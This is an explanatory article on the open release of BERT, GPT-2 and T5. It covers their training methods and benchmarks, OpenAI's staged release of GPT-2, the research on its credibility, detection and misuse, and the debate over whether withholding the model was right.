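# Openly released language models, 2018 to 2020: BERT, GPT-2 and T5

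## How did BERT, GPT-2 and T5 work?

BERT, GPT-2 and T5 are three language models that Google and OpenAI published between October 2018 and 2020. A language model is a program that learns to predict missing text or the text that comes next. Google built BERT and T5 and released each one all at once. OpenAI built GPT-2 and released it in stages over nine months, citing possible misuse. Other people could then download the models and adapt them for their own purposes.

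A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and GPT-2 has one of 50,257. What a model learns is stored as numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts little by little to improve the model's predictions. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. A model has open weights if the public can download them, whether or not its data and training code are also public.

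Before these models, researchers usually built a separate system for each language task and trained it on hand-labelled examples. Devlin and Chang (2018), in *Open Sourcing BERT*, wrote that most task-specific data sets contained only a few thousand to a few hundred thousand examples, while neural networks keep improving with millions or billions. Pre-training gets round this shortage by first training a model on large amounts of unlabelled text. The text itself supplies the labels, for example when the model has to predict a hidden word. Fine-tuning, which takes much less computation, then adapts the model to a particular task. Roberts and Raffel (2020), in *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5*, traced the method's success to a group of models from 2018, among them BERT and OpenAI's first GPT.

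In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the T5 paper, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020) tested how much the first stage, pre-training, helped by training the same network on each task with and without it. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the network scored 83.3 with pre-training and 66.2 without. Pre-training made almost no difference on English-to-French translation, where labelled examples are plentiful, and both scores round to 39.8.

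### One sentence, three training tasks

All three models are Transformers, a neural network design from 2017. Its main operation, self-attention, gives every position in a text a new representation, which is a weighted average of the representations at other positions:

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the network's representation of token j, and the network computes the weights wᵢⱼ from the text. Encoders and decoders differ in which weights can be nonzero. In an encoder, each position can use information from every other position. In a decoder, wᵢⱼ is zero whenever j comes after i, so each position uses information only from itself and earlier text. This restriction lets a decoder write by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the text.

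BERT is an encoder, GPT-2 is a decoder, and T5 has both. T5's encoder processes the input, and its decoder uses the encoder's output as it generates text. Raffel and colleagues illustrate several training tasks with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", which can serve as an example for all three models.

| Model | What goes in | What the model must predict |
|---|---|---|
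| BERT | Thank you (mask) (mask) me to your party apple week. | "for", "inviting" and "last", each in its own place |
| GPT-2 | Thank you for | "inviting"; then, after "Thank you for inviting", the word "me"; and so on |
| T5 | Thank you (gap 1) me to your party (gap 2) week. | (gap 1) for inviting (gap 2) last (end) |

The BERT and T5 rows hide three words out of ten, about twice the real rate, to make the pattern easier to see. The word "apple" is out of place on purpose.

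### BERT: filling in blanks

A model that reads only from left to right processes "Thank you for" without access to the word "party" later in the sentence. This is a handicap in tasks such as finding the answer to a question in a passage, because the words after a phrase often determine what it means. But an ordinary next-word predictor cannot use context from both directions, because with several layers of attention, information about each word would indirectly reach the model's prediction of that word and make the task trivial.

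In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict hidden words. They picked 15% of the token positions at random and had the model predict the original tokens. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They used this mixture because the mask token never appears in fine-tuning, so a model that had learned to make predictions only at masks would be badly prepared. Since the input doesn't show which unmasked tokens must be predicted or which have been replaced, BERT must keep a usable representation of every token. Leaving some words unchanged biases that representation towards the actual word. Random replacement affects only 1.5% of all tokens, too few to do visible harm.

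This mixture made little difference to BERT's accuracy after fine-tuning on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Devlin and colleagues measured 84.2% with the mixture and 84.3% when they used the mask token every time. The mixture did help when they froze BERT and fed its representations to a separate program that tags names in text, which scored 94.9 with the mixture and 94.0 with the mask token alone.

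BERT was also trained on next-sentence prediction. Given two passages, it had to predict whether the second followed the first in the source text. Half the time it did, and half the time the second passage came from elsewhere in the collection. For example, a sentence about a man going to the store might be paired with the next sentence, about him buying a gallon of milk, or with an unrelated one about penguins. Devlin and colleagues added the task because question answering and inference depend on how two texts relate, which predicting single words does not directly teach.

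Google trained two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters, on 3.3 billion words: 800 million from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. Fine-tuning then adds very little. For question answering it adds only two lists of numbers, S and E, which score each token as the start or the end of the answer. If Tᵢ is BERT's final representation of token i, the chance that the answer starts there is

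P(start at i) = e^(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(S·Tⱼ)

and the best-scoring pair of start and end wins. Starting from the pre-trained model, anyone could reproduce every result in the paper in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a unit of Google's rented AI hardware.

Reading the context on both sides of a word helped BERT, though far more on some tasks than on others. On the official GLUE leaderboard the larger BERT scored 80.5 and OpenAI's first GPT 72.8, but this gap overstates the benefit of two-sided reading, since the larger BERT was about three times GPT's size and had four times as much text. The smaller BERT, which Google built to match GPT in size, averaged 79.6 against GPT's 75.1 on eight of the GLUE tasks. A more controlled test kept the data and the size fixed, left out next-sentence prediction, and changed only the direction of reading. Switching from two-sided to left-to-right reading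 lowered the score by 10 points on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in Wikipedia passages (87.9 to 77.8), by 9 on a test of recognising paraphrases, and by under 2 on MNLI.

Google published BERT's code and its pre-trained weights.

### GPT-2: predicting what comes next

OpenAI kept the older left-to-right objective and made the model and its data much larger. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, write the probability of a text x, made up of tokens s₁ to sₙ, as a product:

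p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. For the example sentence, the model multiplies the probability of "Thank" by that of "you" after "Thank", then by that of "for" after "Thank you", and so on. Training raises this product for real text. The trained model can then assign a probability to any text, and it can generate text by repeatedly picking a likely next token.

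Radford and colleagues hypothesized that this objective would teach GPT-2 tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do. For example, a web article might quote a French phrase and give the English in brackets, and a model that learns to predict the English well has learned a little translation. They wanted varied text of decent quality but found much of the raw web unintelligible, so they relied on users of Reddit, a discussion site, to filter it. They took only pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, the site's measure of approval. The resulting dataset, WebText, contained 40GB of text from about 8 million pages. They removed Wikipedia pages because many tests draw on them.

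They trained four sizes, with 124M, 355M, 774M and 1.5B parameters. (OpenAI first gave the three smaller ones as 117M, 345M and 762M.) They then tested the models zero-shot, that is, without any training on examples of the task. The usual measure for prediction is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as an even choice among ten options, so lower is better. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when a person would need at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. GPT-2's 1.5B model cut the best perplexity on LAMBADA from 99 to 8.6, which raised the typical probability given to the right word from about 1% to nearly 12%. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives human perplexity as roughly 1 to 2.

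The Winograd Schema Challenge tests common sense through ambiguous pronouns. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader knows at once that "they" refers to the councilmen. GPT-2 raised the record from 63.7% to 70.7%, while humans score above 92%. The test has only 273 questions, so the gain is about 19 questions.

To check whether GPT-2 had memorised the tests, Radford and colleagues looked for runs of eight words that the test sets shared with its training data, WebText. The average overlap was 3.2%, lower than the overlap between those tests and their own training sets. Leaving out every overlapping LAMBADA passage moved the perplexity only from 8.6 to 8.7.

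GPT-2 was weak at tasks that called for a particular kind of text, such as summaries or translations. To get a summary of a news article, the researchers added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long, didn't read") after the article and let the model continue. The results scored 21.4 on the standard measure of word overlap with human summaries, barely above the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. The score fell by 6.4 points without the hint, so the hint did steer the model toward summarizing. GPT-2 translated English into French slightly worse than word-by-word substitution with a dictionary. It did better from French into English, scoring 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of agreement with human translations, but the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. The researchers were surprised that it could translate even this well, because they had filtered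 out non-English pages and later found only 10MB of French in the training data.

GPT-2 answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly, and the smallest model answered no more than 1.0%. Radford and colleagues called the zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practice. But scores rose steadily with model size on many tasks, and even the largest model had not learned all it could from WebText. OpenAI initially withheld the largest model's weights.

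### T5: every task as text

Google's T5, short for Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer, takes text as input and produces text as output for every task. A short prefix names the task. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", the model should write "Das ist gut." Asked whether hating pigeons implies feeling animosity towards them, it should write "entailment". For similarity ratings, Raffel and colleagues rounded the scores to the nearest 0.2 and converted them to text, so 2.57 became the string "2.6". GPT-2 also took its tasks as text, but T5 learned them from labelled examples in fine-tuning.

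In pre-training, T5 learns to fill gaps in text, as BERT does. A single numbered marker replaces each run of missing words, and the decoder writes out only what is missing, as the table above shows. These short outputs reduce the computation needed for training. For the final models, the researchers removed 15% of the tokens, in runs averaging three tokens long, a method they call span corruption.

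The text came from Common Crawl, a public archive that yields about 20TB of scraped text a month, most of it menus, error messages and gibberish. The researchers took April 2019 and filtered it with simple rules:

- They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and had at least three words, and dropped lines that mentioned Javascript.
- They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, with placeholder text, with a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or with any word from a list of obscene terms.
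- They kept one copy of any three-sentence passage that recurred, and only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English.

These crude rules left about 750GB of text, called the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. A model trained on the unfiltered 6.1TB did worse on every benchmark reported.

Because every task used the same format, Raffel and colleagues could change one part of the method at a time and compare the results. The design of the network made a large difference. With equal computation per example, an encoder with a decoder scored 83.3 on GLUE, while a decoder alone scored 74.7. The encoder-decoder had twice as many parameters, but it still scored 82.8 when the encoder and decoder shared weights, which made the parameter counts equal. Most of the gap arose because the decoder alone processed the input in one direction only. Its score rose to 81.8 when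 it could use context from both directions within the input.

Training a model to fill gaps also worked better than training it to predict the continuation of a text (83.0 against 80.7 on GLUE), and both worked better than training it to put shuffled words back in order (73.2). The choice of gap-filling method made little difference, and neither did hiding 25% of the tokens instead of 10%.

In the comparison of data sets, Wikipedia plus books, which BERT had been trained on, beat C4 by 73.2 to 71.4 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. Nearly all of that lead came from one reading test that draws heavily on fiction. The researchers also imitated WebText, which OpenAI had not released, and their 17GB version matched or beat C4 on most benchmarks. They stayed with C4 because the final models would train on about a trillion tokens, and a small data set would have to be repeated hundreds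 of times. In their tests, repeating the data 64 times did little damage, but repeating it 4,096 times cut the SuperGLUE score from 71.4 to 59.3.

The final models ranged from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The largest scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, where the previous best was 84.6 and humans scored 89.8, and it set records on 18 of 24 tasks. It set none in translation, which Raffel and colleagues attributed partly to pre-training on English alone. Most of the improvement came from size. The SuperGLUE score rose from 76.2 for the 220-million-parameter version to 88.9 for the largest, while the improvements in method, measured at the smaller size with the same amount of training text, added less than 2 points.

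Google published T5's code, the weights of all five sizes and C4. Raffel and colleagues said they released them because pre-trained models are most useful to people who have little data of their own.

### What became of the designs

These scores are now outdated, but the designs have lasted, some better than others. The decoder-only design came last in the T5 comparison, yet *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, says that decoder-only models have largely replaced encoder-decoder ones for general-purpose work. It attributes this to their broad abilities and simple prompt-and-response use.

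In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind suspect that the success of the GPT models drove the shift to decoder-only models more than any failing of the encoder-decoder design. They trained both designs at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the decoder-only models made better use of computing power and were far ahead on tasks with few or no examples. After fine-tuning on a large collection of tasks written as instructions, the encoder-decoder models caught up, and they needed less computing power to run. This is consistent with the older result, because Raffel and colleagues had compared models only after fine-tuning, and the decoder's great advantage lies in what it can do without fine-tuning.

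Google still develops the T5 line on a small scale. *T5Gemma 2* (2025) describes open encoder-decoder models with up to 4 billion parameters each in the encoder and the decoder. Their training starts from the weights of a decoder-only model rather than from scratch.

BERT's encoder design is still heavily used, but for a narrower range of tasks that don't require writing text, such as sorting texts into categories and finding relevant documents. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) counted 90 million downloads of the smaller BERT in March 2025, more than six years after its release. They also trained encoders and decoders on identical data and found that encoders still did better at classification and retrieval. On MNLI, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion, even after they had retrained the decoder to fill in blanks. Much larger decoders top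 some leaderboards for these tasks, so the reasons to choose an encoder are speed and cost. *mmBERT* (2025) notes that encoders mostly stay below a billion parameters, while decoders have reached the trillions. Newer encoders such as ModernBERT have also overtaken BERT at the same size. In the tests by Weller and colleagues, ModernBERT averaged 88.4 on GLUE and BERT 84.7.

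## How did OpenAI stage the release of GPT-2, and what did it learn?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published the smallest of its four versions, with 124M parameters, along with a paper and text-generation code. It withheld the three larger models' weights, the WebText data set and the training code. OpenAI feared that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It named four such uses: misleading news articles, online impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

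The largest model could write a page or more of coherent text, though it made errors such as describing fires burning under water. On topics common in its training data, about half of its samples were reasonable. OpenAI had also fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews to write reviews for a given star rating and type of product. The company expected such models to make fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper.

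OpenAI called its decision an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for a debate about publication norms, the shared expectations about what researchers publish, when and to whom. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but did not mention in its February post releasing the larger models later.

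### The four steps

That changed in May, when OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, which meant publishing a family of models gradually, with time between steps to study the effects. MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), described this as a revision of the company's stance. OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), treats the February release as the first stage.

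| Date (2019) | Model | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124M | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355M | Sample texts from all four models, part of WebText, a simple detector |
| August | 774M | First version of the report, a template legal agreement |
| November | 1.5B | Updated report, a stronger detector |

Before releasing the 355M model in May, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model, and how much human help this took. It looked at demonstrations such as the review generator, at signs of real use, and at what experts inferred about uses it could not see. It also weighed how soon others would build and publish similar models, the demand for beneficial uses, and outside experts' advice. It judged the 355M model riskier than the 124M one but much less risky than the 1.5B one, and thought many groups could already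 train a model like the 355M one.

OpenAI did not say how much each factor counted or what result would have stopped the next step. In August it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774M model, could change its plan to release the 1.5B model. It did not say how serious either would have to be.

By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It had also seen people use the smaller models to complete computer code, correct grammar, write poetry and run games and chatbots, and it expected larger models to bring more such benefits. By November other organisations had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give later developers "a test case of a full staged release process". Jack Clark, its policy director, had told MIT Technology Review in August that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle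 high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

### Early access for researchers

While the larger models were still private, OpenAI gave four institutions access to GPT-2 for research. Cornell University studied whether readers believed its text, and a center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text from fine-tuned versions, and the University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. Partners signed a legal agreement to receive the model itself, generated text through a secure interface, or did both.

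The agreement, which Solaiman and colleagues summarise, allowed partners to use the model only for non-commercial research on approved uses and forbade them to pass it on. Partners had to update OpenAI every four weeks and show it any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. They also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. These terms reduced the risk of leaks but gave OpenAI some control over what its evaluators could publish. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), the journal article that resulted from the Cornell work, had one co-author who worked at OpenAI, although Sarah Kreps's personal research funds paid for the study.

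The November report contains results from Cornell and Middlebury but none from Texas or Oregon. OpenAI also ran some bias tests of its own, reading at least 100 outputs for each prompt. GPT-2 tended to portray criminals as male and to associate the word "God" with Christianity. The 774M and 1.5B models did not differ significantly in their biases on gender, race or religion.

### Did readers believe GPT-2's text?

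Kreps and Miles McCain took the opening of a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had each of the three larger GPT-2 models write 20 continuations. They kept the three or four most readable from each set, dropping texts that had bad grammar or factual errors or strayed from the topic. One of the weaker outputs drifted from North Korea to Easter cakes. They then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, how credible the stories were.

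About 66% of readers found the 355M model's stories credible, compared with around 75% for the 774M and 1.5B models. The larger models' scores were statistically similar to the real article's, and one 774M story scored higher than the original. In August, OpenAI had reported a wider gap for one group of readers, 72% for GPT-2 and 83% for the Times, and said such results made it more cautious about releasing models.

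Kreps and McCain deliberately picked the best texts, as a propagandist would, so the results describe GPT-2 working with a human editor. Each model's score also depends on three or four texts about a single event. The comparison between model sizes is imprecise too. According to the *Appendix* (2020) to the journal article, the researchers surveyed readers of each model's texts on a different date. They always gave the 355M model two sentences of the source article, but gave the larger models only one sentence for half of their texts. A shorter opening gives a model less to imitate, so this may have hidden part of the larger models' advantage.

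In October, Kreps and McCain ran a follow-up without hand-picking the stories. OpenAI used each model to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of the same article, and a short program removed advertisements, newsletter prompts and unfinished endings. About 200 people per model each read a different story and rated it from 1 to 4 on how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

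The average was 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model. The top score corresponds to an average rating just under 3 out of 4. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. OpenAI gave this as a reason to release the 1.5B model, since it seemed to add little to what the public already had.

An average could miss an advantage that matters to someone who uses only the best outputs. Solaiman and colleagues thought the 1.5B model was better mainly in its best outputs, since 19 of its 200 readers gave full marks, compared with 14 for the 774M model. But a difference of five readers could easily arise by chance, and the researchers found no sign of a difference between the two models when they compared the full spread of scores (p = 0.956 in the *Appendix*, meaning that two equally good models would show a gap at least this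 large about 96% of the time).

The follow-up included no real article, so it does not show how close unedited GPT-2 text came to journalism. The readers' comments help explain the high scores. Many people who noticed errors or missing sources still judged a story by whether it sounded plausible. One wrote, "Sounds like something Trump would let happen." Some suspected fake news, but nobody wrote that the author might not be human.

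Believable text does not necessarily change minds. In a third experiment, with 1,506 people, Kreps and colleagues used the 1.5B model to continue stories about Central American migrants from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news outlets. They found that none of the stories changed readers' attitudes to immigration. But each person read only one story, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a long campaign.

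### Could software detect it?

OpenAI published sample texts in May to help others build detectors of GPT-2's output. Its own simple detector used only the frequencies of words and word pairs. On an even mix of human and GPT-2 text, where guessing would be right half the time, it was right 88% of the time for the 124M model but only 74% for the 1.5B model.

How well the detector works depends a lot on how GPT-2 chooses its words. Those scores are for text in which GPT-2 drew each token from its whole vocabulary, according to the probabilities it had computed. When it drew only from the 40 most likely tokens, a method called top-k sampling, the same detector scored 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. By contrast, Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues in which people found top-k text harder to recognise than text produced by other methods.

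For the November release, OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, which learns by filling in blanks as BERT does, to tell GPT-2's text from human writing. It was right about 95% of the time on text from the 1.5B model. RoBERTa consistently did better than a fine-tuned GPT-2 of the same size, perhaps because it can use the context on both sides of a word.

The detector's accuracy depended heavily on the sampling method used to produce its training text. A detector trained only on top-k text from the 1.5B model scored 99% on other top-k text but about 50%, no better than guessing, on text drawn from the whole vocabulary. Training on nucleus-sampled text from the same model raised accuracy to between 94% and 97% for every model size and sampling method. In nucleus sampling, the model draws from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share, such as 90%. Short texts remained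 harder to classify, and accuracy passed 90% only at about 70 English words, which is longer than many social media posts.

Fine-tuning gives an attacker another way to avoid detection. OpenAI tested a method that used the original GPT-2's probabilities to recognise its text. The method was 83% to 85% accurate on top-k samples, but its accuracy fell to 76% on text from a version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

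Even 95% accuracy is too low for a detector used alone. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 out of 10,000 posts, and the detector misclassifies 5% of human posts and 5% of GPT-2 posts. It would catch 95 of GPT-2's posts but also flag 495 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be false alarms. OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. It recommended combining detectors with human judgment and with metadata, such as how quickly someone wrote a text or how many accounts share an internet address. It published the RoBERTa detector to help researchers, but acknowledged that attackers could use it to practise evading detection.

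### Did anyone misuse it?

The Middlebury researchers tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They fine-tuned separate copies on writings from four extremist ideologies, then compared the vocabulary and themes of the output with those of the originals. The output mostly matched the ideology of its source, with occasional contradictions. A detector built for Grover, a similar model that writes news, missed most of the text from the fine-tuned copies. But it almost never labelled human writing as machine text, so the researchers argued that an account would deserve suspicion even if the detector flagged only one or two per cent of its posts. This works only if the false alarm rate is much lower than that, and their sample was too small to show that it was.

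OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns to see whether anyone was trying to misuse GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues distinguished three kinds of attacker: people with few skills or resources, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded expert groups, such as state-backed ones. They found people discussing misuse and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse. These people showed little understanding of machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Some people later discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw nobody writing code to do it.

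Solaiman and colleagues concluded that less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought. They acknowledged that they could learn little from monitoring public forums about expert groups, which they considered the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

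The effect of the delay is even harder to judge. There was no comparison case in which OpenAI released all four models at once, so the lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay worked or that there was little misuse to prevent. Most of the evidence about public use also came from smaller models, because OpenAI kept its 1.5B model private for the whole period, although two students published a replica in August. The announcement also affected the results, since Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early talk of misuse to its media coverage.

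Nine months may also have been too short for the feared misuse to appear. Clark, by then at the AI company Anthropic, discussed the decision again in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark's comparison with financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

### What OpenAI recommended

Solaiman and colleagues' three recommendations to AI developers included creating better frameworks for weighing the benefits and harms of a release in advance, which OpenAI had found difficult. They also recommended involving researchers from several disciplines when systems affect people outside the field. OpenAI had already begun a project on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, whose members include several large technology companies.

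They also wanted to make it easier for outside researchers to study the risks of an unreleased model. OpenAI had negotiated each agreement in detail and concluded that no standard contract would suit everyone. One alternative was to vet researchers once and give them access to several models on the same terms, much as some genomics projects share data. But each additional partner increases the risk of a leak or a hack, and private sharing can put researchers with little computing power at a disadvantage.

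The last recommendation was that AI organisations should talk to each other more about unpublished work. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, and afterwards it could find out little about how far others had got in replicating the model. It therefore could not tell how much time withholding the model would gain.

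## Was OpenAI right to hold GPT-2 back?

OpenAI's announcement in February 2019 divided people who work on AI. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many machine learning researchers saw it as an attempt to create hype and a threat to academic openness. People in AI policy were mostly glad that someone had begun to develop norms for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

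### Would openness have protected people better?

In an open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, asked OpenAI to publish the full model. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb protects nobody from it, but that deception works badly on people who expect it. In his example, Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people then knew that photographs could be altered, while Photoshop did little damage because everyone knew about it. Zhang concluded that the best protection against machine-written text was to show as many people as possible what GPT-2 could do.

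Zhang also argued that open code lets researchers check a result and build on it. OpenAI's reputation rested on earlier work that others could examine, and if it stopped publishing, other laboratories might do the same.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried mainly about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support for a cause. Fake comments in a dispute over American internet rules had been easy to spot because nearly all of them followed the same format. A model like GPT-2 could word each one differently at almost no cost.

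Zelikman also thought that the Photoshop comparison ignored the harm scepticism could do. People mostly use pictures to support what they say in words, so a public that distrusted all text would lose far more than one that distrusted photographs. Websites might have to verify every user's identity. Readers might believe only people they already trusted, which would reinforce echo chambers.

The Cornell experiments offer some support for Zelikman, since no reader in the October follow-up suggested that the author might be a machine, even after months of headlines about GPT-2. This is only a partial test of Zhang's argument, because the largest model was still private and few of those readers are likely to have tried the smaller ones. But Zhang was wrong about GPT-2's unselected output, which the letter had described as much worse than OpenAI's chosen samples. According to a later correction,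 Zhang had linked to the wrong page, and the right samples were "much closer to the cherry-picked stories".

Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less about what OpenAI should do than the titles of their pieces suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for especially dangerous deceptive technologies, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date. Zelikman wanted OpenAI to share the model with some non-profit institutions under contract, and expected a copy to appear online within months anyway. OpenAI arranged contracts with research partners but never set a release date.

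The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2 but criticised how it did so. EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at danger without giving a detailed analysis to support this, and had refused access to academics. This criticism was fair in February but less so later, because by August OpenAI had four research partners and had published a long report.

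### Whom did the delay hold back?

Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, called OpenAI's approach counterproductive. In an online discussion that VentureBeat reported in February 2019, Anandkumar argued that the approach hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who have the least access to resources, and did little to stop malicious groups from building their own copy. OpenAI had already published the ideas those groups would need.

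In the same discussion, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI said the lab was being cautious because it was not highly confident that people would use the model for more good than harm. They also mentioned a possible partnership scheme for vetted researchers. Neither point resolves the complaint about who would be disadvantaged.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated what it would cost to train GPT-2. Howard started from the first GPT, which eight graphics processors had taken a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed that it would need ten eight-processor machines for a month. At $7.34 an hour each, the machines would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone in less of a hurry could buy eight processors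 and finish in ten months for about $20,000.

A government could easily afford this, but many small organisations could not. Howard thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign power that wanted to expand its disinformation campaigns. He thought the best defence was for large numbers of affected people to use the same tools to recognise and answer the disinformation, which they could not do if the model was withheld.

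Anandkumar's argument is strong for well-funded attackers, and Zelikman conceded that large companies and governments could build their own versions. The argument is weaker for people with little money or skill, who can't use a model they can't download. The delay was therefore most effective against this second group, but OpenAI's own monitoring later suggested that such people were doing little with the models already available.

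### Was it a publicity stunt?

François Chollet, who created the machine learning library Keras, was among those who called the announcement fear-mongering and a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Howard found that academics who study language processing mostly complained that the model was nothing special and didn't deserve media coverage, and that there was no reason to keep it private except to generate hype.

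Howard agreed that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model the same team had published months earlier. But he argued that in technology the hard part is often showing that something can be done. He had warned about the misuse of pre-trained language models for some time, and the wider community took notice only when OpenAI demonstrated GPT-2. Every layperson he talked to about it was stunned.

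GPT-2 looked more remarkable on some tests than on others. Zelikman pointed to its huge improvement on LAMBADA. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it lowered the best perplexity from 18.3 to 17.48. That is a gain of under 5%, although GPT-2, unlike the previous best model, had not trained on WikiText-103.

Howard's defence of the announcement makes the decision to withhold the model harder to justify. If the hard part is showing what is possible, OpenAI did that the day it announced GPT-2. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), three researchers at the software company Salesforce, similarly wrote in *Pretrained AI Models* that knowing something can be done often spurs others more than a detailed description does. They also doubted that AI developers could regulate themselves while competing for the top place on public leaderboards.

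Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that OpenAI gave selected news outlets limited access to a demonstration version of GPT-2. This made the charge of publicity-seeking easier to believe. But a company that sincerely feared misuse would also have wanted journalists to warn the public, so the press access doesn't settle OpenAI's motive.

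Howard was undecided about whether OpenAI should release the model. He compared the question to computer security, where researchers who find a flaw normally help others prepare before they publish the details. He did not want the equivalent of a zero-day attack, which comes without such warning, to become normal in AI. But he also thought that withholding the model would mean fewer defences and less public understanding.

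### Did replication make the delay pointless?

OpenAI expected that holding GPT-2 back would limit replication at first and gain time for discussion, not prevent it entirely. Three projects in 2019 tested this expectation.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in early June that he had trained a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Leahy (2019), in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, promised to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. Google supplied most of the computing power free through a research programme, and he described the hardware as more powerful than OpenAI's.

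On 13 June, after talks with OpenAI and other researchers, Leahy announced that he would keep the model private. He still stood by most of his original case for release. He changed his mind because he thought that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers should by then be used to respecting one another's safety concerns.

OpenAI had meanwhile helped Leahy measure the model properly. The table below shows the perplexities from his *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019) and the records that GPT-2 had beaten. Lower perplexity is better.

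| Test | GPT-2 1.5B | Record before GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 39.14 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 99 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 46.54 | 202.29 |

Leahy's copy did worse than the older records on all three tests, and he judged it less dangerous as a text generator than even the 124M model, which was already public. He had used the right number of parameters and enough hardware, but he had to guess at unpublished training details, so OpenAI's withholding of the training code made a difference for at least a few months. Leahy believed that the faults were easy to fix and that someone could save computation by starting from his weights. Still, he kept little of value from the public by withholding the model, so his decision is weak evidence that such appeals would work on someone with a full-strength copy.

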